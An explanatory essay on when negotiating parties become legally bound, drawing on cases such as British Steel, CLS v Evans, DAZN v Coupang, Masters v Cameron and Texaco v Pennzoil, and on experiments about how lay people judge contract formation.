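Mr Justice Robert Goff found that the two companies had no contract. They had never settled whose standard terms would apply. Cleveland Bridge's terms put no limit on the seller's liability for delay, while British Steel's excluded that liability altogether. Goff thought it would be "an extraordinary result" if British Steel had accepted unlimited liability merely by starting work on request, when it would never have signed a contract on those terms. British Steel was therefore entitled to a reasonable sum for the castings, and Cleveland Bridge had no claim for lateness because British Steel had never promised a date.

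Lawyers call this remedy *quantum meruit*, Latin for "the amount he deserves". According to a Local Government Lawyer guide for public authorities, it covers work already done, whereas contract damages also cover the profit the contractor would have earned on the rest. Suppose a builder agrees to do a job for £100,000, expecting it to cost £80,000, and the customer wrongly stops the job halfway, when the builder has spent £40,000. With a binding contract, the builder can recover £60,000, made up of its spending and the £20,000 profit it expected. Without one, it gets only a fair price for half the job, perhaps £50,000.

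A builder that has priced a job too low may prefer to have no contract. ERDC, which was building sports facilities for Brunel University, kept working after its last letter of intent expired. When the formal contract arrived, ERDC refused to sign and demanded a reasonable sum instead of the contract rates, the trade magazine Building reports. Both sides accepted that ERDC should be paid a reasonable sum for the later work, but they disagreed about how to measure it. Fenwick Elliott's *Letters of Intent* explains that ERDC wanted its costs plus a profit, while the university wanted to keep the method of valuation from the letters. The university relied on an earlier ruling that a builder should not be better off because the parties failed to conclude a contract. The law has no fixed formula for a reasonable sum, so parties without a contract may end up disputing a price they had already agreed.

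Clarke saw no conflict between *British Steel* and decisions that had found a contract where work had already been done. Work by one side and payment by the other are strong evidence that both meant to be bound, but not proof. Cleveland Bridge and British Steel were still arguing over terms they regarded as essential, while RTS and Müller had agreed on theirs.

### A spending cap in place of a contract

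Clarke drew the moral that parties should "agree first" and "start work later". Companies still often start work first. Mirza (2024), in *Caps on employer liability*, describes letters of intent as common in construction when the parties are keen to start before they finalise the contract.

*CLS Civil Engineering Limited v WJG Evans and Sons* (2024), a Technology and Construction Court case, concerned a library, shops and three flats in Narberth, Wales. In August 2021 the developer, CLS, emailed the builder a letter of intent with a contract price of £910,000. CLS promised to pay up to £150,000 plus VAT for work in the meantime. The builder asked for a change to the letter and did not sign it, but started work later that month.

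CLS and the builder expected to sign a formal contract but never agreed on its terms. CLS sent a draft in October 2021 with weekly damages for delay and other terms that the builder said were not in the tender documents. Instead of signing a contract, CLS raised the cap to £300,000, £500,000, £800,000 and finally £1.1 million. In February 2023 the builder reached that limit, and CLS refused to award it a contract and ordered it off the site. The builder valued its work at £1,413,669.

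The judge held the builder to the letter's £1.1 million cap. The builder had accepted the letter by starting work, and had acknowledged the cap at least six times, often while asking for more. Its lawyer argued that the parties had agreed to the industry's standard contract terms by October 2021, as RTS and Müller had agreed to theirs. The judge rejected this because the parties were still negotiating those terms. By its own valuation, the builder had done £313,669 of work it could not charge for.

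In *British Steel*, Goff had called this kind of arrangement an "if" contract, in which one party asks for work and promises to pay for it if the other does it. Both sides in *Mowlem v Stena* accepted that a series of letters of intent had worked this way. The builder makes no promise to finish, so it can stop, but it can claim only what the letter offers. A well-drafted cap therefore removes one uncertainty in *RTS*, the price of unfinished work, and the builder has to watch its own spending.

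### What happens after the end date

The four-week letter of intent was due to expire in March, but Müller's production deadline was in September, so everyone could see that RTS would be in the middle of the job when the letter expired. The letter covered RTS's expenses until then, but the companies had not agreed what would apply if the work continued.

RTS and Müller could have agreed that RTS would stop on the end date unless Müller renewed the letter in writing. The Narberth builder used its cap in much this way. When it warned in July 2022 that all work should stop, CLS raised the limit the same afternoon, and in October CLS raised it again within the hour. The builder lost money because it let the work run past the last limit before withdrawing its staff. For Müller, though, a stop in May would have put the September deadline at risk.

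The alternative was to let the letter continue until both companies signed the full contract or one gave notice. That would have fixed the price, but the letter put no limit on RTS's liability, which was a small risk over four weeks but a large one over a whole project. A rule for carrying on has to settle the terms as well as the date. RTS and Müller could have done both in one sentence: "If RTS continues at Müller's request after 27 May, the price and the liability limits in the latest draft will bind both of us until we sign or either gives 14 days' notice."

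## A deal closed by email and WhatsApp with no label: DAZN v Coupang

When the sports broadcaster DAZN and the South Korean online retailer Coupang fell out in March 2025, they had exchanged only calls and messages, whereas RTS had delivered most of a production line before anyone questioned whether it had a contract. DAZN's and Coupang's executives had negotiated by WhatsApp and telephone. Coupang then made an offer in a short email, and DAZN accepted it in another. Neither side wrote "subject to contract". When a rival offered DAZN twice the price, DAZN argued that it had never been bound.

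### Three months of messages and two emails

FIFA, football's world governing body, had licensed DAZN to broadcast the 2025 Club World Cup worldwide. DAZN could sublicense the rights to the summer tournament for 32 clubs country by country, subject to FIFA's conditions. Coupang wanted the South Korean rights for its streaming service, Coupang Play. Interest there was high because a local team, Ulsan HD, was due to compete, according to Brick Court Chambers' *They think it's all over* (2025).

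The Court of Appeal's judgment in *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp* (2025) sets out the messages. In December 2024 John Lee, Coupang's head of sports, congratulated Andrea Radrizzani, a director of DAZN's ultimate parent company, on winning the global rights. Radrizzani suggested discussing South Korea. At the end of January he sent Lee FIFA's rules for sublicensees and asked for more than $2 million, which Lee said was too much. Lee later asked whether Coupang could have exclusive rights, and Radrizzani said no. On 25 February Radrizzani reported a $2 million offer from another bidder, but said he would push for Coupang if it paid $1.7 million. He gave Lee until 27 February to decide.

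Lee offered the $1.7 million in a call that day. Just over an hour later his colleague Danny Kim emailed Radrizzani a "proposal" that captured Coupang's "intention" to acquire the rights. Kim listed five terms:

- the 2025 Club World Cup;
- live broadcast and video-on-demand rights;
- South Korea as the territory;
- co-exclusivity with DAZN, so that no third company could show the matches there;
- a price of $1.7 million.

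He added that Coupang was "eager to move on to the contractual phase".

Radrizzani told Lee to wait until Monday for "official feedback", so that DAZN could inform the other bidders properly. On Monday, 3 March, he messaged Lee that the "deal is confirmed". Charles Ma, who ran DAZN's media rights in Asia-Pacific, then emailed Lee and Kim that "we will accept Coupang Play's offer", and that DAZN would "start contract drafting and hope to share the draft for your agreement soon". Ma told Kim on WhatsApp that he had sent the email "to formalise our acceptance".

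The next afternoon Radrizzani told Lee that DAZN had received an offer of $3.5 million and that he was working internally "to stay committed in what agreed". The offer came from Naver, a South Korean internet company. When Lee protested that they had finalised the deal, Radrizzani answered, "I know". Over the following week DAZN's executives blamed their legal team for the missing draft, and Ma advised Coupang to start promoting the tournament without waiting for it. By 12 March Naver had raised its bid to $4.5 million. Ma told Lee that the Coupang deal had been "a closed case". On 14 March Lee warned that Coupang would have to take legal action if DAZN's management did not honour the deal, and Radrizzani replied, "I understand".

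### Why the judges found a contract

Judge Pelling tried the case in the Commercial Court on 16 May and ruled for Coupang three days later. Both sides had agreed not to cross-examine witnesses, so he worked from the written statements and the messages. The record was incomplete because WhatsApp logs voice calls but not what was said on them, and Radrizzani gave no statement. The Court of Appeal heard DAZN's appeal on 6 June, eight days before the first match. It dismissed the appeal that afternoon and gave its reasons in August.

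On appeal, the companies disputed only whether they had meant to be bound, because DAZN did not argue that the five terms were too incomplete to enforce. DAZN said that Kim's email was not an offer and that Ma's was not a clear acceptance. In any case, it said, both companies expected to be bound only when they signed the contract Ma had promised to draft.

Lord Justice Popplewell, who gave the main judgment, began with the whole course of the negotiations, including what the executives wrote after 3 March. He said that a judge who reads one message alone can wrongly conclude that there was or wasn't a deal. He also said that business people write loosely, so a judge should look for the sense of their messages and not parse them like a lawyer's draft. Because the tournament was soon, the companies were more likely to have wanted a binding deal before they settled every detail.

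DAZN's best textual argument rested on the phrase "contractual phase". DAZN said Kim was describing a later stage, in which the companies would decide whether to make a contract. Popplewell thought Kim meant the stage that DAZN's acceptance would begin. Taken alone, the phrase could have either meaning. But Radrizzani had asked for an offer, Lee had promised one, and DAZN's own reply called the email an offer and accepted it.

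The missing label counted against DAZN, though not heavily. Popplewell listed it as one of seven points in Coupang's favour, after quoting an earlier judgment that the label's absence does not settle the matter. DAZN knew the phrase "subject to contract" and had used it with other companies in draft heads of terms (summaries of a deal's main points), but chose not to use it or anything like it with Coupang. Popplewell acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because those drafts were much more detailed than Kim's five lines.

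Evidence of industry practice also helped Coupang. Lee said that people who trade in sports rights often agree terms by telephone or WhatsApp and then formalise them by email, especially when time is short. A long contract usually follows, but sometimes the parties carry out the deal without one. Warren Palk, a DAZN executive who oversaw sublicensing, said in his statement that nothing was binding until both companies signed, but also that DAZN usually negotiated "binding heads of terms" before the long contract. Popplewell concluded that both sides accepted that companies in this business can be bound before they sign the full document, and that the industry has no presumption to the contrary.

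He called messages in which parties treat themselves as already bound "powerful evidence" of a contract, even when they were sent after the alleged contract was made. Radrizzani had not disputed that the deal was final, nor told Lee that Coupang had no grounds to sue. Ma's advice to start marketing would have made little sense if DAZN had still been free to withdraw. DAZN pointed out that Kim had promised not to publicise anything without telling DAZN first, which could suggest that Coupang still needed permission. Popplewell thought this was ordinary courtesy between two companies that would share the rights.

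DWF's *Digital dialogue, legal consequences* (2025) links the decision with *Jaevee Homes v Fincham*, an English case from earlier that year, and concludes that WhatsApp messages and emails can make a binding contract without a signed document. Because DAZN had left open whether it would be bound before signing, it was held to $1.7 million and could not sell the same rights to Naver for $2.8 million more. If Ma had accepted "subject to contract", DAZN would almost certainly have been free to sell to Naver instead.

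### The injunction and the meaning of "co-exclusively"

Judge Pelling declared that Coupang had the rights and granted an injunction, a court order forbidding DAZN to break the agreement. DAZN could not sell the South Korean rights to anyone else or supply the match feed to anyone but Coupang and the platforms that DAZN or its affiliates owned. The judge acted at once because Coupang might not have been able to get back to court before the tournament.

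DAZN accepted the ban on a second sale but objected to the limit on the feed, which would keep the matches off its YouTube channel. Whether it could use YouTube depended on the word "co-exclusively", which the executives had never defined. DAZN offered wording from heads of terms it had used before, but Coupang had not agreed to those terms.

Lord Justice Arnold, who dealt with this part of the appeal, saw no reason why viewers would pay for the subscription service on which Coupang planned to show the tournament if they could watch it free on YouTube. He upheld the order, which still allowed DAZN to stream through its own app. A full contract could have included an exception for YouTube if Coupang had agreed to one. Without a full contract, the judges had to choose between the two companies' readings of one word, with almost no evidence about how DAZN's channel worked.

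### What "a formal contract will follow" can mean

Sentences like Ma's about a draft contract are common, and courts have long disagreed about their legal effect. The High Court of Australia classified the possible effects in *Masters v Cameron*, its 1954 decision on the sale of a farm.

Violet Cameron agreed in writing to sell about 5,000 acres in Western Australia to Norman Masters and his wife for £17,500. Masters paid a £1,750 deposit to her agent. Before there was a formal contract, he moved some of his goods into the house, altered the building and spread fertiliser and seed on the land. Cameron sold her sheep and bought a house in Perth. The buyers then ran into financial difficulties and withdrew, and both sides claimed the deposit. Cameron lost because she had made the sale subject to a formal contract. She had added that condition to protect herself, since she had inherited the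 farm and wanted legal advice, but it also left the buyers free to withdraw.

The judges said that parties who agree terms and plan a formal contract may mean one of three things. They may have settled every term and intend to be bound at once, but want a fuller or more precise version with the same effect. They may have settled every term but made some part of the performance wait for the document, as in an earlier Australian case where a buyer had to pay "on the signing of the contract". Both sides must then sign, and a court can order them to. Or they may intend to make no bargain until they sign, as the judges found in Cameron's case.

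Australian judges later recognised a fourth meaning, usually traced to the New South Wales case *Baulkham Hills Private Hospital v GR Securities* (1986). The parties are bound at once by the terms they have agreed, but expect to replace them with a fuller contract that contains additional terms, if both consent to them. The later document may therefore change the deal rather than merely restate it. If the parties never agree on the additions, they remain bound by the original terms.

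One sentence from Ma would have shown which of these he meant:

| What the formal contract does | What Ma could have written | DAZN's position when Naver bid $3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Restates a finished deal | "We accept, and our lawyers will write up these terms." | Bound, with no right to add terms |
| Triggers performance | "We accept, and you will pay when we both sign." | Bound to sign, with no payment due until then |
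| Creates the deal | "We accept, subject to contract." | Free to sell to Naver |
| Replaces a first deal with a fuller one | "These five terms bind us now, and we will propose others." | Bound by the five terms, with any others needing Coupang's consent |

Ma's actual email fits the last row best. He offered to share a draft "for your agreement", which suggests it would contain something new for Coupang to consider, and FIFA's conditions were likely to add terms about promotion. So DAZN was promising more than a tidier copy of Kim's list. Neither company had made payment or access to the matches depend on a signature. DAZN argued, in effect, for the third row, but its executives had accepted an offer without reservation and then spoken of the deal as done.

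The Court of Appeal relied on a 2024 English judgment about the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, rather than on the Australian classes, though the judgment comes very close to the fourth class. Lord Justice Males said in it that parties can be bound even though they expect a formal document that "may include terms which have not yet been agreed". The quarrel over YouTube shows the risk of that arrangement, because the first deal has to work by itself if the parties never agree the second.

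### When people think they are bound

The executives who closed this deal bought and sold rights for a living. Other people might have disagreed about whether two emails made a contract. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015), in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, put similar questions to people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2015), in *Intuitive Formalism in Contract*, asked 100 people to pick the first moment at which an American court would find an enforceable contract, and paid a bonus for correct answers. In one story, Pam advertises a used Toyota on Facebook for about $2,000. Doug emails, "I'll buy it!", and offers to bring a cheque the next day. Pam replies, "Yes! I'll see you tomorrow." Her reply makes the contract, and the participants had been told to assume that emails could do so. Only 24 per cent chose her reply,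 18 per cent chose Doug's email, and 51 per cent thought there was no contract until Doug paid.

In another story, a builder hands a homeowner a written offer and asks for a telephone call to accept it. The homeowner signs the papers alone that night and calls the next morning. A third of the participants correctly chose the call, but most chose the signature, although the builder could not have known about it. More than half also chose the signature when a woman signed a builder's form at home and posted it the next day, although the law treats posting the form as the acceptance. An earlier version of the study, with a different online panel, produced very similar answers.

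Three further experiments tested whether feeling bound changes what people do. In each, participants could back out without penalty, so a rational shopper should have ignored whether a contract existed.

The simplest experiment used car insurance at $77 a month. Half of the 296 participants read that they had signed a contract they could cancel within three days, and the other half read that their contract would not start for three days. On a scale from 1 to 7, the second group, who did not yet have a contract, rated their likelihood of calling a competitor at 5.1, against 4.2 for the first. They were also more willing to switch to save $7 a month (4.5 against 3.9). Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan's *The Psychology of Contract Precautions* had found the same pattern among law students who imagined leasing a car.

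In the next experiment, nearly 300 people imagined buying a used car and then finding a similar one for $250 less. Each participant was at one of four stages in the first purchase. The share who would buy the cheaper car or were not sure was 88.3 per cent among those who had only left the dealer a voicemail, 80.8 per cent after they had made an offer, 60.8 per cent after the dealer accepted it, and 42.8 per cent after they had signed and paid. Acceptance made a clear difference, even though many people in the Toyota story did not think it created a contract. Yet participants rated withdrawal as hardly more immoral after acceptance (2.1 out of 7) than before it (2.0).

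The last experiment involved no promise. Participants had told the owner of a Toyota that they would pay $2,300 if it was clean and drove well. When the owner had cleaned it before advertising, 84.3 per cent said they would drop the deal to save $300 elsewhere. When the owner cleaned it for them and took down the "For Sale" sign, 70 per cent said so. That gap could be due to chance, but the second group wanted a larger saving before they would drop the deal, typically $200 instead of $100.

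Wilkinson-Ryan later tested the effect of signing on its own. Participants imagined agreeing to sell a boat for $12,000, with a three-day waiting period in which either side could cancel, and then hearing from someone who would pay $12,500. Of those who had signed an agreement of sale, 30.3 per cent would cancel, compared with 44 per cent of those who had only agreed verbally. The signed group did not think cancelling was significantly more wrong than the verbal group did, so signing seems to make people keep a deal for some reason other than guilt.

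All of these answers came from people imagining a purchase. An experiment with real money, reported in Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment*, found that formal words had a different effect. Zev Eigen and Hoffman paid 2,000 people online to divide a sum between two others, then let them back out and take some of the money for themselves. Most people in every group kept to their division. A formal statement that they had received something in return made no significant difference, but an actual payment of between 25 cents and a dollar made them keep to it more often. Even a notice that they had *not* made a contract made them keep to it more often. People may therefore still feel committed after a notice like "subject to contract", even where they are legally free to back out.

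Habits may also be changing. Hoffman (2016), in *From Promise to Form*, tested a large, nationally representative American sample and found that younger people, who had made more contracts online, were more likely than older people to accept that contracts can be formed online and to doubt that spoken ones count.

Under the law applied in *DAZN*, the parties were committed at the emailed "yes", the point that only about a quarter of the participants in the Toyota story chose. Someone who thinks that contracts begin with a signature could send Ma's email without suspecting that it closed off a better offer, and the objective test gives that person little help.

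The experiments also raise doubt about how much the later messages proved. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman concluded that people tie legal duties to signatures but feel moral duties that grow as a deal advances. So Radrizzani's promise to "stay committed" could have expressed loyalty to Lee, not a belief that DAZN had a contract, and "I understand", his reply to the threat of legal action, could have been sympathy. But the case against DAZN also relied on the fact that Ma had called Coupang's email an offer and accepted it, before Naver's bid gave anyone a reason to choose words carefully.

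## Whether Getty Oil had already been sold: Texaco v. Pennzoil

Naver outbid Coupang for DAZN's football rights, but the courts held DAZN to its deal with Coupang, and Naver did not get the rights. The oil company Texaco was in much the same position as Naver in January 1984. Pennzoil, a smaller oil company, believed it had just agreed to buy three-sevenths of Getty Oil, but Texaco offered the sellers more and got the whole company. Pennzoil sued Texaco, and in November 1985 a Houston jury awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion, then the largest civil verdict in history.

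Getty Oil's press release on the first deal, with Pennzoil, announced an "agreement in principle" and made the transaction "subject to execution of a definitive merger agreement", which nobody ever signed. Texaco argued that these words left the sellers free to deal with someone else. According to Pennzoil, the sellers had already concluded the sale the night before the release.

### Five days in January 1984

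Two shareholders could together decide Getty Oil's future. The Sarah C. Getty Trust held 40.2 per cent of the shares, and its only trustee was Gordon Getty, a son of the oil tycoon J. Paul Getty. The J. Paul Getty Museum, whose president was Harold Williams, held 11.8 per cent, and public investors held the rest. Gordon Getty and Williams both sat on the company's board, where Getty was openly at odds with the management.

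According to the Texas appeals court's opinion in *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil, Co* (Warren, 1987), Pennzoil made a public offer in late December 1983 for 16 million Getty shares at $100 each, when they were trading at about $80, and its chief executive, Hugh Liedtke, met Gordon Getty in a New York hotel on New Year's Day. The two men talked for two hours and shook hands on terms, according to *The Legacy of Pennzoil v. Texaco 40 Years Later* (Curriden and Shrake, 2025), which draws on interviews with lawyers from the case.

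Lawyers then put the plan into a four-page "Memorandum of Agreement" with these main terms:

- the Museum and the public shareholders would receive $110 a share;
- Pennzoil would own three-sevenths of Getty Oil and the Trust four-sevenths;
- the two owners would try in good faith for a year to agree on a restructuring, and would otherwise divide the company's assets in the same proportions.

The memorandum needed the approval of Getty Oil's board and would lapse unless the board gave it at the meeting that began on 2 January. Liedtke and Gordon Getty signed before the meeting, and Williams signed soon after it started. The holders of 52 per cent of the shares had therefore signed, but nobody signed for the company. In a "Dear Hugh" letter to Liedtke, Gordon Getty also promised to support the plan and, if the board refused it, to vote to replace the directors, subject only to his duties as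 a trustee.

According to *Pennzoil v. Texaco* (Yudof and Jeffers, 1988), the board rejected the price by nine votes to six. Jeffers was one of Pennzoil's trial lawyers. The directors decided to ask for $110 plus a $10 debenture, a form of IOU, and broke off at 3 a.m. on 3 January. Pennzoil's banker reacted badly. That morning Getty Oil's own banker, Geoffrey Boisi, began calling other companies to seek a higher bid.

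In the afternoon Pennzoil offered $110 plus a "stub" of at least $3, to be paid later from the sale of a Getty subsidiary. The Museum's lawyer thought Pennzoil would raise the stub to $5 if the board made a firm offer. On Williams's motion, the board voted 15 to 1 to accept "the Pennzoil proposal" provided the stub was $5. Pennzoil accepted during a recess, according to its witnesses, and the board heard this before it adjourned. Arthur Liman, a lawyer for Pennzoil's bankers, testified that directors shook his hand and told him, "You've got yourself a deal."

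Getty Oil issued its press release on the morning of 4 January, and Pennzoil issued an identical one later that day. Boisi kept calling other companies. Texaco spent the day studying Pennzoil's terms and hired a bank to advise on a bid. On 5 January, Pennzoil's lawyers were working on the formal contract. An associate was on her way to join them when the Museum's lawyer, Martin Lipton, told her to come to a meeting with Texaco instead. At that meeting the Museum agreed to sell its shares to Texaco.

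That night Gordon Getty accepted $125 a share for the Trust. His advisers had warned him that Texaco could buy most of the other shares and leave the Trust a powerless minority shareholder. At noon on 6 January the Getty Oil board voted to take Texaco's offer and to withdraw its "counter-proposal" to Pennzoil, as though Pennzoil had never accepted it. Texaco eventually paid $128 a share.

### Why Pennzoil sued Texaco

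Pennzoil first sued in Delaware for an order making the Getty parties carry out their deal. On 6 February 1984 the judge refused to block Texaco's purchase before a trial. He thought Pennzoil would probably prove it had a contract, but that money would be an adequate remedy. Texaco had not yet filed a formal answer, so Pennzoil could drop its Delaware claim against Texaco. Two days later Pennzoil sued Texaco in Houston, Pennzoil's home city, where it could have a jury.

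Pennzoil sued Texaco for interference with a contract. This is a tort, a civil wrong for which someone can sue without having a contract with the wrongdoer. Epstein's *The Pirates of Pennzoil* traces the tort to *Lumley v Gye*, an English case of 1854 in which an opera manager sued a rival for luring away a singer under contract to him. Pennzoil had to prove that it had a contract with the Getty parties, that Texaco knew about it and actively persuaded them to break it, and that Pennzoil lost money as a result. Suing in tort let Pennzoil claim damages under more generous rules than contract law's, as well as punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer.

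As a condition of selling, the Museum and the Trust demanded that Texaco indemnify them, meaning that it would cover any claim Pennzoil made against them. The Museum refused to guarantee that its sale to Texaco would not breach the memorandum. It also made Texaco promise it at least $112.50 a share, the current value of Pennzoil's $110 plus its delayed $5, if the Texaco deal fell through. Texaco's president, Alfred DeCrane, asked his lawyers about the indemnity. He testified that they told him Texaco's only exposure would be the cost of litigation.

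Texaco argued that several people, including Boisi, Lipton and Getty Oil's chief executive, had repeatedly told it that there was no binding deal with Pennzoil. Pennzoil pointed to the indemnities and to notes from Texaco's planning meetings. Someone had written in the notes that Texaco had "24 hours" to "stop the train", and that it should "create concern" in Gordon Getty that he would take a loss. The jury found that Texaco had knowingly interfered.

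Texaco could not escape liability by showing that it honestly believed there was no agreement. The trial judge, Solomon Casseb, told the jurors that Texaco knew of the agreement if it knew the facts that gave rise to it, even if it believed those facts did not create one. An outsider to the deal therefore bore the risk of misjudging the legal effect of the sellers' words.

New York law determined whether those facts created a contract, because the parties had negotiated in New York and both sides accepted that its law applied. Texas law governed procedure, so a jury decided the kind of question that English judges decided in *Joanne Properties* and *DAZN*.

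### What the jury answered and what the appeals court reviewed

New York, like England, lets parties bind themselves by a handshake or wait for signatures, and applies an objective test to find out which they intended. Judges there look at four factors. The usual source is *Winston v. Mediafare* (1985), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York about an unsigned settlement:

- whether a party expressly reserved the right not to be bound without a signed document;
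- whether one side partly performed the contract and the other accepted that performance;
- whether the parties had agreed all the terms;
- whether people normally put contracts of that kind in writing.

The Houston jurors did not receive this list. Casseb asked them whether they found that, at the end of the board meeting on 3 January, Pennzoil and the three Getty parties "intended to bind themselves to an agreement" that included the price, the ownership shares and the plan to restructure or divide the company, and they answered, "We do."

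Texaco had asked for an instruction listing circumstances that suggest parties mean to wait for signatures, such as open issues and a complex deal. It had also wanted the jurors to decide whether the parties meant to be bound without signing a definitive merger agreement. Casseb refused both requests. He told the jurors that people may intend to be bound although they plan to sign a fuller document later, or may intend not to be bound until they sign. The jurors were to consider what the parties had shown "to each other". The appeals court accepted that this excluded the assurances Getty's representatives gave to Texaco alone.

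Texaco complained on appeal that Casseb had copied Pennzoil's proposed instructions almost word for word. Yudof and Jeffers print the final instructions and an annotated Pennzoil draft, which share several sentences. But Casseb left out some of the draft's most pointed passages, including one that would have told the jurors they could find a contract even though the parties knew their agreement was subject to a definitive merger agreement.

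The verdict also narrowed what the appeals court had to decide. Its three judges reviewed the jury's finding that the sellers had bound themselves, rather than deciding the question afresh. They asked whether there was more than a "scintilla" of evidence for the finding, and whether it was so far against the weight of the evidence as to be clearly wrong. Texaco's best hope was to show that the parties' own words ruled out a contract so clearly that the trial judge should have decided the point as a matter of law, which is why it relied so heavily on the phrase "subject to".

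### "Subject to execution of a definitive merger agreement"

Texaco's main evidence on the first factor, an express reservation, was the press release. The parties announced that they had "agreed in principle", and that "the transaction" was subject to a definitive merger agreement, approval by Getty Oil's shareholders and government filings. Texaco cited a 1956 New York decision holding that a court must find no contract if the parties made their agreement expressly subject to a formal one. Warren replied that the same decision left cases with less explicit wording to the jury.

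He gave three reasons for putting the Getty release among the less sharply worded cases. The release used plain indicative sentences about what shareholders "will receive" and what Pennzoil "will contribute". The merger agreement appeared in the same paragraph as the filings and the shareholder vote. Pennzoil also presented evidence that these were routine details, and that the merger agreement was a standard document required by Delaware law.

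The third reason was that Warren saw "an arguable difference" between making a transaction subject to conditions and making the agreement itself subject to them. For example, a company can sign a binding contract to buy land subject to planning permission. The purchase may never go through, but the company is not free to change its mind in the meantime. On this reading, Getty Oil was already bound to sell, and only the completion of the sale depended on the conditions.

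This is the weakest part of the court's reasoning. Planning permission and government clearance depend on other people, but the parties themselves decide whether to sign a merger agreement. Parties who make a deal conditional on their own signatures usually want to remain free to back out. Pennzoil answered that the parties here had already committed themselves on 3 January, and that a bound party must negotiate the remaining document in good faith. Casseb had told the jurors that a bound party has this duty, but it arose only if the parties had already bound themselves, which was the point in dispute.

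Texaco relied next on the phrase "agreement in principle". Lawyers for Getty Oil and the Museum had changed "agreement" to that phrase in the draft release, and defence witnesses testified that the lawyers did so to show there was no binding contract. Texaco's witnesses said business people use the phrase to mean that there is no binding contract, or even to invite other bidders. Pennzoil's said business people use it to mean agreement on everything but the details. Getty Oil's chief executive, Sidney Petersen, testified that the phrase meant the parties had to try in good faith to carry out the deal, and that this was true of the deal with Pennzoil.

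Under an objective test, the lawyers' reason for the edit mattered only to the extent that Pennzoil could have inferred it from the words. Because the industry used the words in two ways, the court left their meaning to the jury.

Texaco's last argument on this factor was that Pennzoil's lawyers, in drafts of the formal contract, had made the parties' obligations binding only "after the execution and delivery of this Agreement". Warren found that the phrase introduced a list of things the parties would do, such as ending Pennzoil's public offer, and so mainly set when they would do them. The drafts in *Reprosystem v. SCM*, a case that Texaco cited, had instead stated that the agreement would become "valid and binding" when signed and delivered.

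The press release also carried less weight because of its date. If the parties bound themselves on 3 January, a sentence published the next morning could not free them, though it could be evidence of what they had meant the night before. In *Joanne Properties*, the negotiations were already labelled "subject to contract" when the solicitors agreed a figure.

### Part performance, open terms and the size of the deal

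The second factor was part performance, and there had been hardly any time for it. Pennzoil pointed out that Texaco stepped in about 48 hours after the board meeting. By then Pennzoil had worked on the press release and arranged $1 billion in cash for the Museum's shares. As evidence that there was no contract, Texaco cited Getty Oil's continued search for bidders and Pennzoil's statement to the regulator that it would withdraw its $100 public offer "if" the parties signed a merger agreement. Warren found "little relevant partial performance" beyond the financing, but thought this proved nothing after two days.

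The third factor, agreement on terms, depended on what the board had approved. Texaco's witnesses said the directors had voted only on a price to negotiate from. Pennzoil argued that they had approved the whole memorandum at a higher price, since no other "Pennzoil proposal" was before them. According to Yudof and Jeffers, someone destroyed the original notes of the meeting after litigation began, and the board never approved official minutes. The edited notes record Williams's motion to accept "the Pennzoil proposal" with a $5 stub. The terms in the next day's press release also matched the memorandum except on price.

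Texaco then listed matters that the lawyers were still discussing. The main ones were these:

| Matter | Why Texaco called it open | Pennzoil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the Museum's shares | The memorandum named Getty Oil, but on 4 January the lawyers noticed a possible tax penalty | Pennzoil was willing to buy them, and did not mind which 24 million shares it bought |
| The $5 stub | Nobody had settled who would control the subsidiary's sale or guarantee the payment | Nobody had raised this with Pennzoil before the vote |
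| Public shareholders | Nothing yet ensured that the new owners would go on to buy them out | The memorandum fixed one price for all sellers |
| Employees | Pennzoil had not agreed terms on benefits and dismissal | Pennzoil planned no dismissals, and a Getty lawyer had already sent over standard terms |

The court held that the jury could treat all of these as mechanics. Its wording of the factor helped Pennzoil. The test Warren quoted from *Winston* was whether the parties had agreed "all of the terms", but when he applied it he asked about "all essential terms". A company sale whose lawyers are still drafting fails the first version but can pass the second if the parties care mainly about price and ownership, as Pennzoil said these did.

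On the fourth factor, the court agreed with Texaco that buyers and sellers of a company worth billions would ordinarily expect a signed contract before they considered themselves bound. Warren did not treat this as decisive, because witnesses had described companies that bound themselves with two-page agreements. Getty Oil's banker testified that the Texaco deal had included "one page back-of-the-envelope kinds of agreements". The jury could also conclude that the signed memorandum and the board's vote had satisfied the expectation of a written agreement.

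An English court might well have decided this point differently, because English courts usually infer, as in the Pretoria Energy case, that parties whose lawyers are preparing formal documents do not intend to be bound until they sign. In Texas, the preparation of formal documents was one piece of evidence among many, and the jury decided how much weight to give it.

### How $7.53 billion was worked out

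Pennzoil wanted Getty Oil's proven reserves, the oil and gas that Getty already knew it could extract. Pennzoil's main expert on damages was Thomas Barrow, a former president of Standard Oil of Ohio. He gave the jury three ways to calculate the damages, and the jury used the one based on the cost of replacing the reserves.

Pennzoil's deal with the Getty parties would have given it three-sevenths of the reserves, the equivalent of 1.008 billion barrels, at $3.40 a barrel. Over the previous five years, Pennzoil had spent an average of $10.87 to find each new barrel. The difference of $7.47 a barrel, multiplied by 1.008 billion barrels, is $7.53 billion.

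Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that this was the wrong way to measure the loss, because Pennzoil could have bought reserves from another oil company instead of drilling for them. If a company breaks its promise to make you a chair for $100 and another will make it for $125, you have lost $25, even if making one yourself would cost $500. Epstein estimated that 43 per cent of Getty Oil was worth about $4.3 billion at Texaco's price and would have cost Pennzoil about $3.8 billion, a loss of at most about $500 million. He thought it was arguable that Pennzoil had lost nothing, because oil prices fell after the deal and it had escaped a bad purchase.

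Texaco wanted a similar measure, the gap between the contract price and the market price of the shares. If the market price was Texaco's final $128 a share and Pennzoil's offer was worth $112.50, the gap on the 24 million shares Pennzoil was to buy is $372 million. The jury's figure is about 20 times as large.

Warren rejected that measure because Pennzoil had not been buying shares to resell them. Pennzoil and the Trust would have controlled the company together, and if they could not agree on a restructuring, Pennzoil would have received its own share of the oil. This explains why the share price might understate the loss, but not why the cost of drilling was the right alternative. Several companies knew that Getty Oil was for sale, and if its oil had been worth $10.87 a barrel to an informed buyer, one of them should have offered far more than Texaco did.

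Texaco also argued on appeal that much of Getty's oil was heavy and less valuable, that five years was too short a period for measuring costs, and that $1.86 of the $10.87 was for future development. Removing that $1.86 alone would have cut the award by about $1.9 billion.

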